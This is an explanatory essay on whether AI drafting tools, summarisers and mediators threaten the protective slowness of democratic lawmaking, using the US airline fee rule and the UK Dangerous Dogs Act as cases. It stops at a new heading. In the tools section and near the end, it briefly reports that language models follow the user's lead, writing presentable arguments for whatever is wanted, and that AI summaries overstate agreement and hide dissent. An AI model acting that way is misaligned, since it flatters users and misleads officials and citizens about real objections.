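# AI-Accelerated Policymaking and the Slowness of Democratic Deliberation

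## How does a democracy slow its decisions, and where does AI enter?

AI-accelerated policymaking is the use of artificial intelligence to help make laws and regulations. Officials use it to draft text and sort public comments, and researchers have built systems that propose wording a divided group might accept. Most of these tools use large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to produce and analyse it. The tools save time, but some of the time democracies take is deliberate. Constitutions and statutes require lawmakers to publish proposals, wait, listen and respond before a decision becomes binding. Such delay is protective slowness when it gives people time to find errors, object, organise and reconsider. Much other delay protects no one, such as when a file sits unattended on a desk.

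### The stages of a decision

A statute or an agency's rule passes through roughly seven stages: agenda-setting, consultation, drafting, debate and amendment, adoption, court review and later revision. The order varies. Some governments consult before they draft, while a US agency usually publishes a full draft and then consults on it.

A matter reaches the agenda when a minister announces a bill, a president issues an order or an agency lists a planned rule. The delay at this stage is the wait for staff and legislative hours. AI has entered here as a search tool. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) mentions one that finds existing US regulations to repeal.

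Governments consult the public by collecting written responses, holding hearings or convening mini-publics, which are small groups of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who deliberate on a public question. Reading the responses is slow, and LLMs that condense them, called summarisers, now do some of this work. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes how AI analysis helped the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, deal with over 4,000 long responses on a disputed land-use question. When a group must agree on a common text, an AI mediator can use the members' opinions to propose one for them to endorse.

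Drafting requires lawyers, economists and rounds of comment from other departments. LLMs can help at this stage and in the next, debate and amendment, because they can write an amendment as readily as a bill. Legislatures slow debate and amendment with committees, in which a few members examine the text closely and hear witnesses, and often with a second chamber that can change the bill and send it back. Agencies have no chambers, and their nearest equivalent is the duty to answer objections.

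Adoption means a vote, or a signature and publication, often with a waiting period before the text takes effect. AI has the smallest role here, since office-holders cast the votes and sign. Court review, in which judges decide whether the measure is lawful, can add years. Lawyers on either side can use drafting tools and summarisers to prepare their case, but the judges still have to hear it. The last stage is later revision, and a decision's reversibility is how easily it can be revised, in law and in practice. Some laws carry a sunset clause, which ends them on a set date unless the legislature renews them. Otherwise somebody has to draft a repeal, which takes less time with a drafting tool, and take it through the stages again.

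### What the tools do

An LLM continues a text piece by piece, choosing each piece from those its training has made likely. The choice is partly random, so the same question can get different answers. To draft a rule, an official gives the model instructions. The model also needs the statute, the evidence and earlier rules to do well on specifics. It returns prose in the expected form. Ascher, a lawyer, points out that fluency is only a weak sign of accuracy, and that models tend to follow the user's lead, even writing weak but presentable arguments for whatever the user wants.

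A summariser does the reverse and condenses text. It groups responses by theme and writes a short account of each. A person or the model sets the number of themes and selects which complaints get their own heading. Someone who reads only the summary cannot see what was left out.

An AI mediator works in rounds. Participants write down their views, the system drafts a group statement proposing a shared position, participants rate or criticise it, and the system revises it. The aim is wording that both sides of a divided group will accept, whereas a good summary would report the division.

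Ascher recommends that agencies treat all such output like a junior employee's work, as useful but always needing review, and produce no more of it than their staff can review. An agency lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule agrees with one court case. Checking that it agrees with every relevant case takes about as much work as doing the research again, and the same may be true of checking a summary of thousands of comments. Ascher warned in April 2026 that judgements about LLM quality quickly become outdated. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but an official responsible for a rule will still need to know that the summary is complete.

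### Notice and comment

The best-documented machinery for slowing a decision is the procedure for US agency rules, which have the force of law. Agencies publish over 2,000 final rules a year on average, according to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress). The procedure is notice and comment, and the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) gives the steps:

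1. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and names its legal authority.
2. Anyone may comment, typically for at least 30 days.
3. The agency reviews the comments and may change the text.
4. It publishes the final rule with a statement of basis and purpose and its responses to the comments.
5. The rule takes effect at least 30 days later.

Significant rules also go to a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), before the agency proposes them and again before it issues the final text. Afterwards, someone harmed by the rule can usually sue, and a court can vacate (annul) the rule if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its powers, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required step.

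Major rules, those with large economic effects, have a 60-day wait before they take effect. GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) records that the provision's sponsors wanted Congress to have a chance to reject a rule before businesses spent money on complying. Of 462 major rules from the four years to January 2025, 119 had effective dates that were too early, and the agencies claimed no exception. Agencies can also skip the proposal and comments when they find "good cause", such as an emergency. Of 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, GAO identified 128 that agencies issued as interim or direct final rules without a prior proposal, mostly by claiming good cause. Fifty-five were responses to COVID-19.

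How long the whole procedure takes depends on where one starts counting. In a 2009 report, GAO found an average of about four years across 16 rules, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites the advocacy group Public Citizen's figure of about two and a half years for an economically significant rule, counted from its first listing in the regulatory agenda. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* counts from a later point, the initial notice, and reports a median of 401 days. These figures all stop at the final rule, so they exclude any lawsuit.

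### Three meanings of "slow"

People who call democratic policymaking slow may be referring to any of three kinds of time. Elapsed time runs from the idea to the binding text. Reasoning time is the time officials, legislators or citizens spend thinking the matter through, which includes reading objections, testing an estimate and changing their minds. Opponents' time is the period in which people who dislike the proposal can act against it, such as by finding allies, filing comments, lobbying a committee or going to court. This period allows for contestation, meaning open challenge to a proposal or decision by people who have standing to make it.

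These overlap, but one can change without the others. When a bill waits six months behind other bills, time elapses but nobody thinks about the bill. A comment window gives opponents time to respond, even if officials later ignore every comment.

### One rule, from idea to court

A US rule on airline fees shows how far the three can separate, though AI played no part in the dispute. The rule required airlines and ticket agents to show charges for bags and for changing or cancelling a flight alongside the fare. The Department of Transportation's *Enhancing Transparency of Airline Ancillary Service Fees* (2024) recounts two earlier attempts in its preamble. The department first proposed a rule in 2014 and gave it up in 2016, then proposed a narrower one in January 2017 and withdrew it that December under a presidential order to cut regulation. In July 2021 another president told the department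 to consider trying again.

| Period | Length | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential order to published proposal (July 2021 to October 2022) | 15 months | Officials drafted; an advisory committee heard outside speakers |
| Two comment windows (October 2022 to January 2023, March to April 2023) | 118 days | Anyone could object |
| Close of comments to final rule (April 2023 to April 2024) | nearly 13 months | Officials reasoned and wrote; outsiders had no comment window |
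| Final rule to effective date (April to July 2024) | 62 days | Congress could disapprove; airlines sued |
| First lawsuit to full-court ruling (May 2024 to February 2026) | nearly 21 months | Both sides argued in court |

The rule took a fairly typical amount of time. It went from proposal to final rule in 18 months, somewhat longer than the Cato Institute's median, and from order to final rule in just under three years, close to Public Citizen's average.

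Opponents used their time to ask for an extension because the proposal was complex, and the department added 35 days to the original 60. Two trade associations and Google asked for a public hearing, and the department held one and reopened comments around it. The proposal had given everyone six months to comply and ruled out pop-ups for showing the fees. The final rule allowed pop-ups and gave most of those it covered at least a year.

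The trouble arose during the 13 months when only officials were at work. In 2022 the department had said it could not quantify whether the benefits would exceed the costs. It then found a study by Nicholas Rupp, dated December 2023, eight months after comments had closed. In that study, 46 percent of student participants considered baggage fees when they searched for fares. The airlines' trade association had argued that the information mattered to only one passenger in five. The department based the low end of its new estimate on the 46 percent figure. It estimated net benefits of between $30 million and $254 million a year, with a 53 percent chance that they were positive.

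Airlines sued ten days after publication, and in July 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the rule while the case was pending. In *Airlines for America v. Department of Transportation*, Judge Haynes (2025) wrote for a three-judge panel that the department had the power to make such rules but had violated the required procedure, because the study supplied a basic assumption that nobody outside the department had been able to challenge. A year later, the full court vacated the rule in the Fifth Circuit's *Airlines for America v. United States Department of Transportation* (2026). By then the department conceded the error, but it was also under a new president and planned to redesign or rescind the rule anyway, so the concession was probably partly political. The department has since restored the 2011 standards.

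So the department had years overall and more than a year to work through its reasoning after the comments closed, but opponents did not get a few weeks to examine one number.

If its staff had had current AI tools in 2023, they could have used a summariser to sort the comments and a drafting tool to write much of the preamble, which might have cut months from those 13. The comment windows, the hearing, the 60-day wait and the right to sue would have stayed the same. If officials had still read the main objections and argued about the estimates, the tools would have reduced elapsed time without reducing reasoning time. The months saved would have been enough for another comment window, on the Rupp study.

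The same tools could also have cut all three. Officials who pass on a summary and a set of machine-written replies without checking them have given up their reasoning time. Opponents can lose time even if the deadline stays the same, because 60 days gives them less time per page to study a 900-page proposal than a 90-page one. Commenters on the airline rule already needed more time for a text that people wrote. And if an agency uses a drafting tool to produce a repeal and then claims good cause, opponents can't respond until the repeal is final.

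US policy has moved in that direction without AI. The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025) describes a memo in which OIRA's acting head, Jeffrey Clark, encourages agencies to bypass notice and comment when they repeal rules they now consider unlawful. For repeals that rest on a factual record, the memo presumptively limits OIRA's review to 28 days, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *OIRA Memo on Agency Deregulation*. The earlier maximum was 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

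Two questions about the AI tools remain open. The first is whether faster drafting will exceed scrutiny capacity, the amount of drafting that officials, legislators, courts and the public can check in a given time. Ascher's proposal to let human review set the pace is only advice, and notice and comment does not limit how much text an agency may produce. The second is whether smoother agreement hides dissent. Weinberg warns that AI summaries tend to make people sound more united than they were, and an AI mediator is meant to produce agreement. People who lost the argument and cannot find their objection in the final text may not know they have something to contest, however many days the law allows them.

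## What does slowness protect, and at what cost?

The airline fee rule fell because opponents had no chance to examine one study. Catching mistakes is the most familiar reason to slow a decision down, but writers on democracy have given at least four others. Time can let public passions cool, let opponents organise, let people form new views, and deter weak proposals by making them harder to pursue. These are separate causal claims, since a waiting period that gives an agency's lawyers time to find errors may do nothing for a tenants' group that hears about the rule a week before the deadline.

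### Madison's second chamber

The classic case for slow lawmaking comes from two essays defending the proposed US Constitution. In one of them, *The Federalist 62* (1788), James Madison argued for a Senate because he thought a single large assembly would "yield to the impulse of sudden and violent passions". He also expected honest mistakes from legislators who came from private life, served briefly and had no lasting reason to study the law. As evidence, he cited the acts that repealed, explained or amended earlier ones, which he called "so many monuments of deficient wisdom". He thought American governments made too many laws, too easily, and that choosing lawmakers did voters little good if the laws were too long to read.

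In *Federalist, no. 63*, Madison considered errors by the public itself. He trusted the "cool and deliberate sense of the community" to win in the end. But people stirred by passion, or misled by others with something to gain, might demand something they would soon regret. A respected body could then "suspend the blow" until they had thought again. Athens had no such safeguard, he wrote, and would sentence citizens to drink hemlock one day and decree statues of them the next.

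Much of this is a case for having a second group of people review laws, with delay as a by-product. Madison's senators would be older and fewer than the representatives and would serve for six years, and he relied on those qualities to catch errors. If a legislature lacks careful reviewers, careful reviewers who work fast would serve it just as well. The argument about passion does depend on delay, since a fast Senate could vote while everyone was still angry. Madison admitted that requiring two majorities "may in some instances be injurious as well as beneficial", but he accepted the risk because he feared passing hasty laws more than failing to pass good ones. People who need a law that does not yet exist may weigh those dangers the other way.

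### Political time

Madison worried that assemblies moved too fast, while more recent theorists worry that everything around them does. In *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'*, Michael Saward (2015) quotes the political theorist Sheldon Wolin, who wrote in 1997 that political time is "out of synch" with the economy and popular culture. Innovation and replacement drive the economy and popular culture, while democratic politics requires deliberating and mediating between people with different interests. Wolin doubted the state's own claim to be democratic and found democracy in brief, "fugitive" moments when people outside the state act together and press their claims on it, so he was not chiefly defending official waiting periods.

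The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa distinguishes three kinds of acceleration: faster technology, faster social change (people now switch occupations within a working life, where their ancestors often kept their parents' trade) and a faster pace of everyday life. William Scheuerman adopts this distinction in *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002). Rosa concludes that existing democratic institutions can no longer steer such rapid changes. Long-range planning suffers too, and Engelsberg Ideas' *Can democracy cope with an age of impatience?* quotes Rosa's verdict that "the time of political projects, it seems, is also over".

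The traditional separation of powers expected executives to act quickly and legislatures and courts to deliberate. In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time*, the political scientist Scheuerman argues that high speed has upset this balance. He had already described the result in *Globalization and Exceptional Powers*: almost everywhere in the advanced liberal world, parliaments had declined and executives had gained "poorly defined grants of substantial legislative power". He finds a similar bias in constitutional change, where speed favours methods that leave out wide public participation. This warns against haste, but it also counts against slowness, because a parliament that takes too long may lose its decisions to a minister even if it keeps all its procedures.

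The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives a reason for care that depends less on such trends. In *Principles of Legislation*, Waldron (2006) looks for principles to govern how legislatures work, rather than principles like Jeremy Bentham's or John Rawls's about which laws are good or just. He considers changing the law a serious act that can cause harm and injustice when done hastily. It seems to follow that legislators owe care to the people their laws will bind, even when a rushed law turns out well.

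Saward thinks the acceleration theorists generalise too far. Governments can sometimes regulate fast-moving investment, yet many have failed to deal with ageing populations and global warming, which develop slowly. Politicians also manage how fast they appear to act. A mayor can promise immediate action in public while consulting widely behind the scenes. The political scientist Kees van Kersbergen, in *SLOMODEMO proposal*, complains that acceleration theory "lacks causal and empirical precision", and Barbehön and Gebhardt (2026), in *When Is Democracy?*, object that Rosa measures time only by the clock and calendar. They survey other theorists who study how politicians use time to justify what they do, for example by calling a decision the last chance. These criticisms do not undermine Scheuerman's description of executive power, but they weaken the claim that speed itself explains it.

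Saward prefers to treat slowness as a matter of design. He suggests formal delays in which a government invites public comment, studies a policy's practical effects or runs a pilot project. Each delay has a purpose, so one can ask whether it achieved it.

### Five mechanisms and how to detect them

If review time catches errors, the final text should contain corrections traceable to a reviewer or a commenter, and laws with longer reviews should need fewer repairs than similar laws with shorter ones. Madison tried to count repairs when he complained about amending acts, but his measure was too rough because legislatures also repeal laws when they change their minds. Review time also has to go to people who can use it. Civil Beat's *The Legislature's Schedule Works Only for the Most Powerful* (2025), an opinion article about Hawaii, argues that an early deadline leaves too little time for the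 subject committees, whose members have the expertise to study a bill. A bill that must go to several committees has to move even sooner, so the bills that touch the most subjects may get the most hurried study.

Cooling would appear as a fall in support between proposal and vote when people have learned nothing new about the proposal. If support falls because somebody found a flaw, that is error-finding instead. A pollster could test for cooling by asking the same people twice. Even a clear drop would not show which opinion was better, because anger at a real injustice also cools, and an overdue reform can fail because the public has moved on.

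Opponents who use a delay to organise leave a public record of new coalitions, late submissions and amendments won by people who were not involved at the start. The best testimony that haste prevents this is in *Fast-track Legislation* (2009), a report by the Constitution Committee of the House of Lords, the UK's upper house. In it, the Clerk of the House of Commons, its senior official, says that in the most extreme cases "public access to the legislative process is virtually impossible". The human rights group JUSTICE told the committee that small organisations often follow several bills at once, so a rushed bill also takes scrutiny away from the others.

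Forming a view differs from cooling because many people start with no view to return to. If delay helps them, more people should end up with an opinion, be able to give reasons for it, and be likely to give the same answer a month later. Deliberative democracy, the family of theories that base legitimacy on public reasoning among free and equal citizens, depends most on this mechanism, whether or not they hold that the reasoning should end in agreement. *In praise of sluggish politics* (Eagleton, 2024) reviews the theorist Jonathan White's case that popular sovereignty consists of open-ended deliberation and that the freedom to reverse course is one of democracy's great virtues.

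Deterrence is the hardest to observe, since its successes are proposals that nobody made. One sign of it would be a rise in weak proposals after they became easier to make. The Lords inquiry contains a hint that difficulty does deter governments. Chris Bryant, then deputy leader of the Commons, told the committee that the difficulty of drafting at speed was one more reason ministers avoided fast-tracking. But difficulty also stops some good proposals, because their backers lack money or staff.

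### Friction that excludes and friction that restrains

William Gao's *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier* argues that democracy depends on some friction, but not all of it. A central question in the essay is who bears the burden of slowness. Gao wrote it to accompany an interview with Schneier, a security technologist whose book *Rewiring Democracy* examines how AI is changing politics.

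Gao's example of friction that excludes people is language barriers, which keep citizens out of political debate and away from government services. Machine translation lowers these barriers. The European Union, with 24 official languages, has invested in translation tools for its debates, and Canada's government has built its own system, GCtranslate. Other friction restrains people who hold power. A state once needed a great many people to watch everyone, and automated surveillance removes that limit. Gao's examples of this, cameras in China and facial recognition in US immigration enforcement, don't concern lawmaking, but the reasoning applies there too, because a minister who needs a team of lawyers to draft a bill has to find them, and some may object.

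Many procedures both restrain government and exclude some of the public. A 60-day comment window restrains the agency, which cannot finish its rule until the window closes, but it also excludes anyone who cannot get through the technical English in time. Translation and plain-language summaries can remove much of that exclusion without shortening the window. Decisions about using AI should therefore consider the restraint and the exclusion separately, rather than treating the whole procedure as friction to reduce or preserve.

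### The costs of delay

Delay favours existing law. A proposal has to get through every stage, while the rule it would replace stays in force without anyone having to defend it. Scheuerman notes that American reformers have complained for more than a century about Article V, which sets out the slow procedure for amending the US Constitution. The critics included suffragists, supporters of a ban on child labour, and New Dealers who wanted an amendment to secure the welfare state. They thought the procedure protected the people who benefited from existing law.

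Slowness also harms people, and the reform of US kidney transplant allocation shows whom it can harm. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) use the case in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* to argue for faster deliberation. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and several helped build an AI mediator, so they have an interest in the conclusion. In the early 2000s, the allocation system gave weight to time on the waiting list and the years of life a patient could expect to gain. Critics asked whether it discriminated against older people, overlooked medical urgency and treated some demographic groups unfairly. Public consultations, with many rounds of feedback from patients, doctors and advocates, led to a new algorithm that weighs ten variables. Medical practitioners and patient groups widely praised it.

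The process took 20 years, which Tessler and colleagues call its only serious limitation. This mattered gravely to patients, because kidneys are scarce and the old rules helped decide who got one while the debate continued. If the reform made allocation fairer, some people lost out because it came late.

It is harder to say how much of the 20 years was necessary. The rounds of feedback evidently helped, because they brought in objections that the original designers had missed or underrated. To find out, one would have to divide the two decades into time spent listening and arguing, time spent on analysis and time spent waiting, and then ask which parts produced the ten variables. An AI system that summarised the feedback or modelled the alternatives overnight would have helped with the analysis, but it would have done little to settle a dispute over whether a younger patient should come before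 an older one, if that was what took the years.

The harm from slowness is easier to see in an emergency. Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* says that a slow response to a pandemic or to climate change would amount to a crime, but it also defends the time that parliaments and courts need.

Sources disagree about who gains from a long process. Tessler and colleagues point out that citizens' assemblies and similar exercises demand a lot of time, so well-resourced groups can dominate them. Madison made nearly the opposite complaint, that frequent changes in the law rewarded "the sagacious, the enterprising and the moneyed few", who watched for each change and profited from it at everyone else's expense. Civil Beat also says compressed deadlines help the powerful. These complaints can both be true, because people without staff struggle to follow a process for years or to notice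 a bill that passes in a week, whereas a paid lobbyist can do either. A process that suited ordinary participants would probably have a moderate length, a well-advertised start and few meetings.

Some writers deny there is a trade-off. Lorna Enow, in *The 30-Day problem* (2026), calls "speed or democracy" a false binary. Enow, a master's student in public policy at Oxford, was responding to a January 2026 Pentagon directive to put the latest AI models into use within 30 days of public release. She argues that slow deliberation reveals risks that hurried deployment overlooks, and that democracies can speed up without giving up oversight. For instance, elected representatives could set broad limits and let standing expert bodies make quick decisions within them, subject to audit and review.

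Her main remedy, though, is to hand decisions from legislators to experts, which is close to the transfer of power that worries Scheuerman. This saves time partly by letting fewer people object before a decision is made. Whether the binary is false depends on which delays a reform removes. Replacing a parliamentary debate with a later audit weakens democracy in a way that clearing a queue does not, even if the change is sometimes worth making.

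### The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991

British lawyers and campaigners have a standard example of the effects of haste. On 8 May 1991, two pit bull terriers attacked Frank Tempest, leaving him with severe facial injuries. Another pit bull attacked a two-year-old, and on 18 May a six-year-old Bradford girl, Rucksana Khan, was very seriously hurt. The Home Secretary, Kenneth Baker, described the three attacks to the Commons on 22 May, according to Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament.

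The Commons took the resulting bill through all its stages in one sitting. The timetable motion, listed in Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 10 June 1991*, ended the second reading (the debate on the bill's general principles) at 10 p.m. and the detailed committee stage at 3 a.m., and allowed one more hour for everything else. Ministers said this gave the bill the equivalent of two full days. Hansard's index for the *Dangerous Dogs Act* records debates in the Lords on 25 June and 18 July and Royal Assent, the last formal step, on 25 July, just over nine weeks after Baker's statement.

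Baker told the Lords inquiry that the Act was meant to eliminate pit bulls bred for fighting and to keep three other breeds out of the country. It provided for mandatory destruction, with no appeal. Owners went to court to argue about what counted as a "pit bull terrier type". Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, blamed poor drafting for a good number of these cases and thought that more time could have prevented them. Baker blamed later amendments, saying the Act had worked well until Parliament in effect removed mandatory destruction and gave owners a reason to keep litigating.

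Critics object more fundamentally to banning dogs by breed at all. The animal charity Battersea, which campaigns for repeal, argues in *Breed-Specific Legislation* that ministers never produced evidence that the chosen breeds caused a disproportionate number of attacks, and that bites have kept rising. Police Professional's *Dangerous dogs* reports a count by another campaigning charity, the RSPCA, in which 21 of 30 deaths in dog-related incidents between 1991 and 2016 involved types of dog the law did not ban.

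That figure is weaker evidence against the Act than it seems. If a ban worked perfectly, all the remaining deaths would be caused by other types of dog, and nobody can tell from the count how many people would have died without one. The other nine deaths are harder for the Act's defenders to explain, since they presumably involved types it was supposed to remove.

The breed ban was less rushed than its reputation suggests. The Home Office had consulted on dogs the year before, and the Lords kept to roughly the usual intervals between stages, but neither stopped the ban. Extra weeks might well have improved the drafting, if lawyers and vets had used them to test the word "type" on actual dogs. Such a delay would have done little harm. As Fox pointed out, nobody seriously expected an outbreak of dog attacks in the next day and a half.

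Delay would have changed the choice to target breeds only if somebody had collected figures on attacks by breed and compared them with the number of dogs of each breed, and if a minister had been willing to change course. Baker said his alternative was to wait for the next session and pass nothing for nearly a year, and that another death in July would have been indefensible. The pressure might have subsided within a year, but there might also have been another attack.

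Later events suggest that time alone was not enough. The Commons passed the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 in a night, but it proved very hard to reverse. Hansard (1995) shows Lord Houghton of Sowerby complaining, in the Act's fourth year, that ministers still refused every attempt to soften it. Thirty-five years after the attacks, the UK Parliament's *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 (Amendment) Bill* (2026), a private member's bill, would make ministers consult the public and publish data on deaths before they banned another type. Critics say the original Act lacked these steps.

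### Does haste make bad law?

One notorious Act cannot settle a general question, and there is little systematic evidence. The Lords committee heard 14 witnesses and received seven written submissions. It identified more than 30 bills that governments had fast-tracked in about 20 years. David Miers, a law professor, put these at under five per cent of the total and was struck by how little academic work existed on such bills.

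The Law Society, which represents solicitors, told the committee that rushed legislation is "invariably bad". The Dangerous Dogs Act was the only fast-tracked law its representative could name that had turned out redundant or unworkable. John McEldowney, a law professor, conceded that the effect of scrutiny on quality was hard to prove, and Baroness Royall, then Leader of the Lords, said some fast-tracked laws had been very good.

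The anti-terrorism cases are better evidence for critics of fast legislation. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974 after bombings in Guildford and Birmingham. The Act would have lapsed after six months, but Parliament renewed it year after year and eventually moved many of its provisions into a permanent statute. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against its seven-day detention power. In 1998, after the Omagh bomb, Parliament passed another Act in two days, and a decade later the Director of Public Prosecutions for England and Wales knew of no prosecution that had used it. Ministers also used emergency powers for purposes other than the original one. In 2008, they froze the assets of an Icelandic bank under a 2001 law passed after the September 11 attacks.

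These examples are some evidence, but they don't isolate the effect of speed. Governments hurry bills when the public is frightened or a court has just upset the law, and a bill written in those conditions might have been bad at any pace. Many of the bills listed in the Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* also fixed problems in existing law. One relieved owners of holiday caravans of a local tax that a 1988 Act had accidentally imposed on them, and another restored powers that the transport police were about to lose through an oversight in the Railways Act 1993. The committee lists neither of those earlier Acts as fast-tracked, so ordinary procedure had let through the errors that these quicker bills corrected.

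New Zealand offers more cases but no better test. Sascha Mueller, in *Where's the Fire?*, reports that one parliament passed 23 bills through all stages, each in a single day and without a select committee, more than twice as many as the previous three parliaments combined. This shows how quickly a majority can make a habit of an exception it finds convenient, but the count doesn't show whether the 23 laws were worse than others. A proper test would match rushed bills with slower ones of similar subject and urgency, then compare how often each group was later corrected or defeated in court.

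The evidence that haste shuts people out is much stronger. Campaigners and parliamentary officials said it does, and Royall, who was defending the government's record, agreed that outsiders could not be as involved as she would wish. A few weeks can make a large difference. The Witness Anonymity Act of 2008 responded to a court ruling that threatened convictions for serious offences, and it took effect about six weeks after that ruling. Ministers consulted the Law Society, which believed it had influenced the text. Its representative called this a model of how to fast-track legislation, although the Commons debated the bill for only six hours and other groups still felt hampered.

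The UK Parliament's Constitution Committee concluded that governments should fast-track legislation only in exceptional circumstances and that ministers should have to make the case for doing so (*Constitution Committee sets out fast-track legislation proposals*, 2009). Governments now answer a standard set of questions when they ask to fast-track a bill. Baroness Laing of Elderslie, a later member of the committee, complained in a debate that ministers had not answered all of them (Parallel Parliament).

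### Which protections need the calendar?

AI can speed up much of the work of finding errors. Within hours, an LLM can compare a draft with existing statutes, look for broken cross-references and invent awkward cases for a definition such as "pit bull terrier type". Other errors depend on facts that only outsiders know, or appear only when people try to live under the rule. With good tools, the airlines could perhaps have examined the Rupp study in a few days, but the department first had to publish it and then wait for their answer. For finding errors, a short review period with the right documents may be more useful than a long one without them.

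Deterrence is the protection that AI weakens most directly, because easier drafting removes the strain that Bryant said made ministers reluctant. Deterrence requires some burden, but delay is only one kind. A legislature could instead, for example, require a minister to publish evidence and defend it in person before a bill can proceed. Making everyone wait longer would be a clumsy substitute, since waiting is little burden to a government that can draft ten bills at once.

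Forming a view takes work and time. Software can shorten the reading by translating a proposal, explaining it and answering questions about it, but people still have to fit the thinking around their jobs and families, and many settle what they think by talking to others over days or weeks. A mini-public can concentrate this into a few weekends for its members, but everyone else still needs the usual amount of time.

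Organising depends more on calendar time. An AI system can alert a group to a bill on the day it appears and draft a submission that evening. But the group's members must still hear about the bill, decide whether they object, find allies and agree on what to ask for, and volunteers may meet only once a month. Organisations with paid staff can use the tools at once, so shorter deadlines could widen their advantage even if everyone had better tools.

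Tempers cool only with time, though time does not guarantee it. Eighteen years after the dog attacks, Baker told the Lords committee that if such attacks happened again, there would be enormous pressure to reform the law as soon as possible.

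## Is agreement the aim of democratic deliberation?

People who get more time to argue over a proposal may come to agree about it, or they may come to understand exactly why they disagree. Theorists of democracy have long disputed which result to hope for, and the answer affects how one judges AI tools that speed up deliberation. An AI mediator that brings a group to agreement in an afternoon has saved it weeks if agreement is the aim, but if the aim is a clear choice between opponents, the mediator may have cut out the arguments that would have made the choice clear.

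Deliberative democrats only partly deserve their reputation for wanting consensus. Their leading theorists expected people to go on disagreeing, and wrote at length about what people who disagree still owe one another. The best-known critics of deliberative democracy, the agonistic democrats, treat lasting conflict between legitimate opponents as the substance of democratic politics.

### Habermas on consensus, compromise and votes

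The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who died in March 2026 aged 96 (Pensky, 2026), based his theory on a distinction between two ways of dealing with people. People act strategically when they try to get their way, possibly by threats or bribes, and communicatively when they try to get others to accept a claim because of the reasons for it. People who argue communicatively have to assume what Habermas called the ideal speech situation, in which anyone able to speak may take part, question or introduce any claim, and express their needs, without being coerced.

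Habermas applied the idea to law in his principle of democracy, under which a statute is legitimate only if it "can meet with the assent of all citizens" in a lawful process of discussion. Jezierska (2019), in *With Habermas against Habermas. Deliberation without Consensus*, points out that this sets the standard at unanimity. But the standard concerns what people could accept after thorough discussion, and Habermas did not expect every discussion to end in agreement. He thought that questions of justice, such as human rights, had answers that could in principle convince everyone, while questions about what kind of community people want to be had answers only for that community. He thought conflicts of interest called for bargaining.

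Habermas also distinguished consensus, in which everyone accepts the result for the same reasons, from compromise, in which their reasons can differ. Suppose landlords and tenants both accept a cap on rents, the landlords because they feared a lower one and the tenants because they had none before. This compromise would become a consensus only if both sides came to think the cap was fair for the same reasons. In *Between Facts and Norms*, his main work on law and democracy, he called a compromise fair if it left everyone better off than no deal, shut out free riders and exploited nobody. He also wanted the parties to have an equal chance to put pressure on each other.

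If bargaining fails too, people vote. Habermas treated a majority decision as a pause in a continuing argument. The minority accepts the result for now because it may still persuade the majority later. If nobody can undo the decision, the minority loses that reason to accept it.

Habermas's later writing supports even less the idea that citizens should converge. Habermas (2006), in *Political Communication in Media Society*, gave deliberation three tasks: collecting issues and information, weighing arguments for and against, and producing yes or no positions that people hold for reasons. He expected public debate outside parliament to do mainly the first and to yield "a plurality of considered public opinions". Habermas (2020), in *Commentary on, Cristina Lafont, Democracy Without Shortcuts*, went further and described citizens' contribution as a well-informed "dissensus" that shows up in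 election results. They need to agree only on the basic intention of their constitution, that they obey laws they give themselves. The blog post *AI system named "Habermas Machine"* (2024) objects that the builders of an AI mediator bearing his name misdescribed his view, and adds that he located agreement and compromise in institutions such as parliaments.

Jezierska still thinks Habermas gave consensus too much weight. If everybody accepted a law for identical reasons, they would have nothing left to discuss, and their agreement would be close to groupthink. Habermas came to accept that a final consensus was not a meaningful goal, but he still held that speakers must aim at it whenever they argue in earnest. Jezierska would instead have them try to understand one another and then vote.

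Whether deliberation aims at agreement or understanding might make little difference in a parliament, because in Habermas's account the members also vote. It matters more to whoever runs a meeting. A facilitator who aims at agreement has a reason to see the last person objecting as a problem, while one who aims at understanding has a reason to ask that person to say more.

### Justifying a decision to people who oppose it

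The American philosopher Joshua Cohen put justification at the centre of democratic deliberation. Peter, in *Deliberative Democracy*, quotes Cohen's ideal of an association that justifies its terms "through public argument and reasoning among equal citizens". For Cohen, an outcome is legitimate if free and equal people could agree to it after reasoning together. He too did not promise that they would agree, even in ideal conditions, and if they did not, they would vote. But in this view the winners still owe the losers reasons that the losers could accept as equals.

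Cohen's test is hard to use in an unequal society. A reader's comment under Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009) quotes Cohen acknowledging that his model and Habermas's have inequalities in power "stipulated away". This is reasonable when describing an ideal, but it means that a real group's agreement has little of the authority of an ideal agreement until someone has checked how much inequalities in power shaped it.

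The American political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson define deliberative democracy partly by decisions that bind people now but stay open to challenge later. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, they call for reasons that people looking for fair terms of cooperation could not reasonably reject. They also permit bargaining between groups, and even secret government operations, if someone justifies using these methods at some point in a deliberative process.

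For lasting moral disputes, Gutmann and Thompson proposed economising on disagreement. People should defend their position with the argument that rejects as little as possible of what their opponents believe, and should look for policies that both sides can support. Defenders and opponents of legal abortion, for example, might campaign together for better maternity care while still fighting over the law. This narrows the dispute without ending it. But people who take this approach too far may leave out the real reason for a proposal because it gives offence, and their opponents then can't respond to that reason.

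### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

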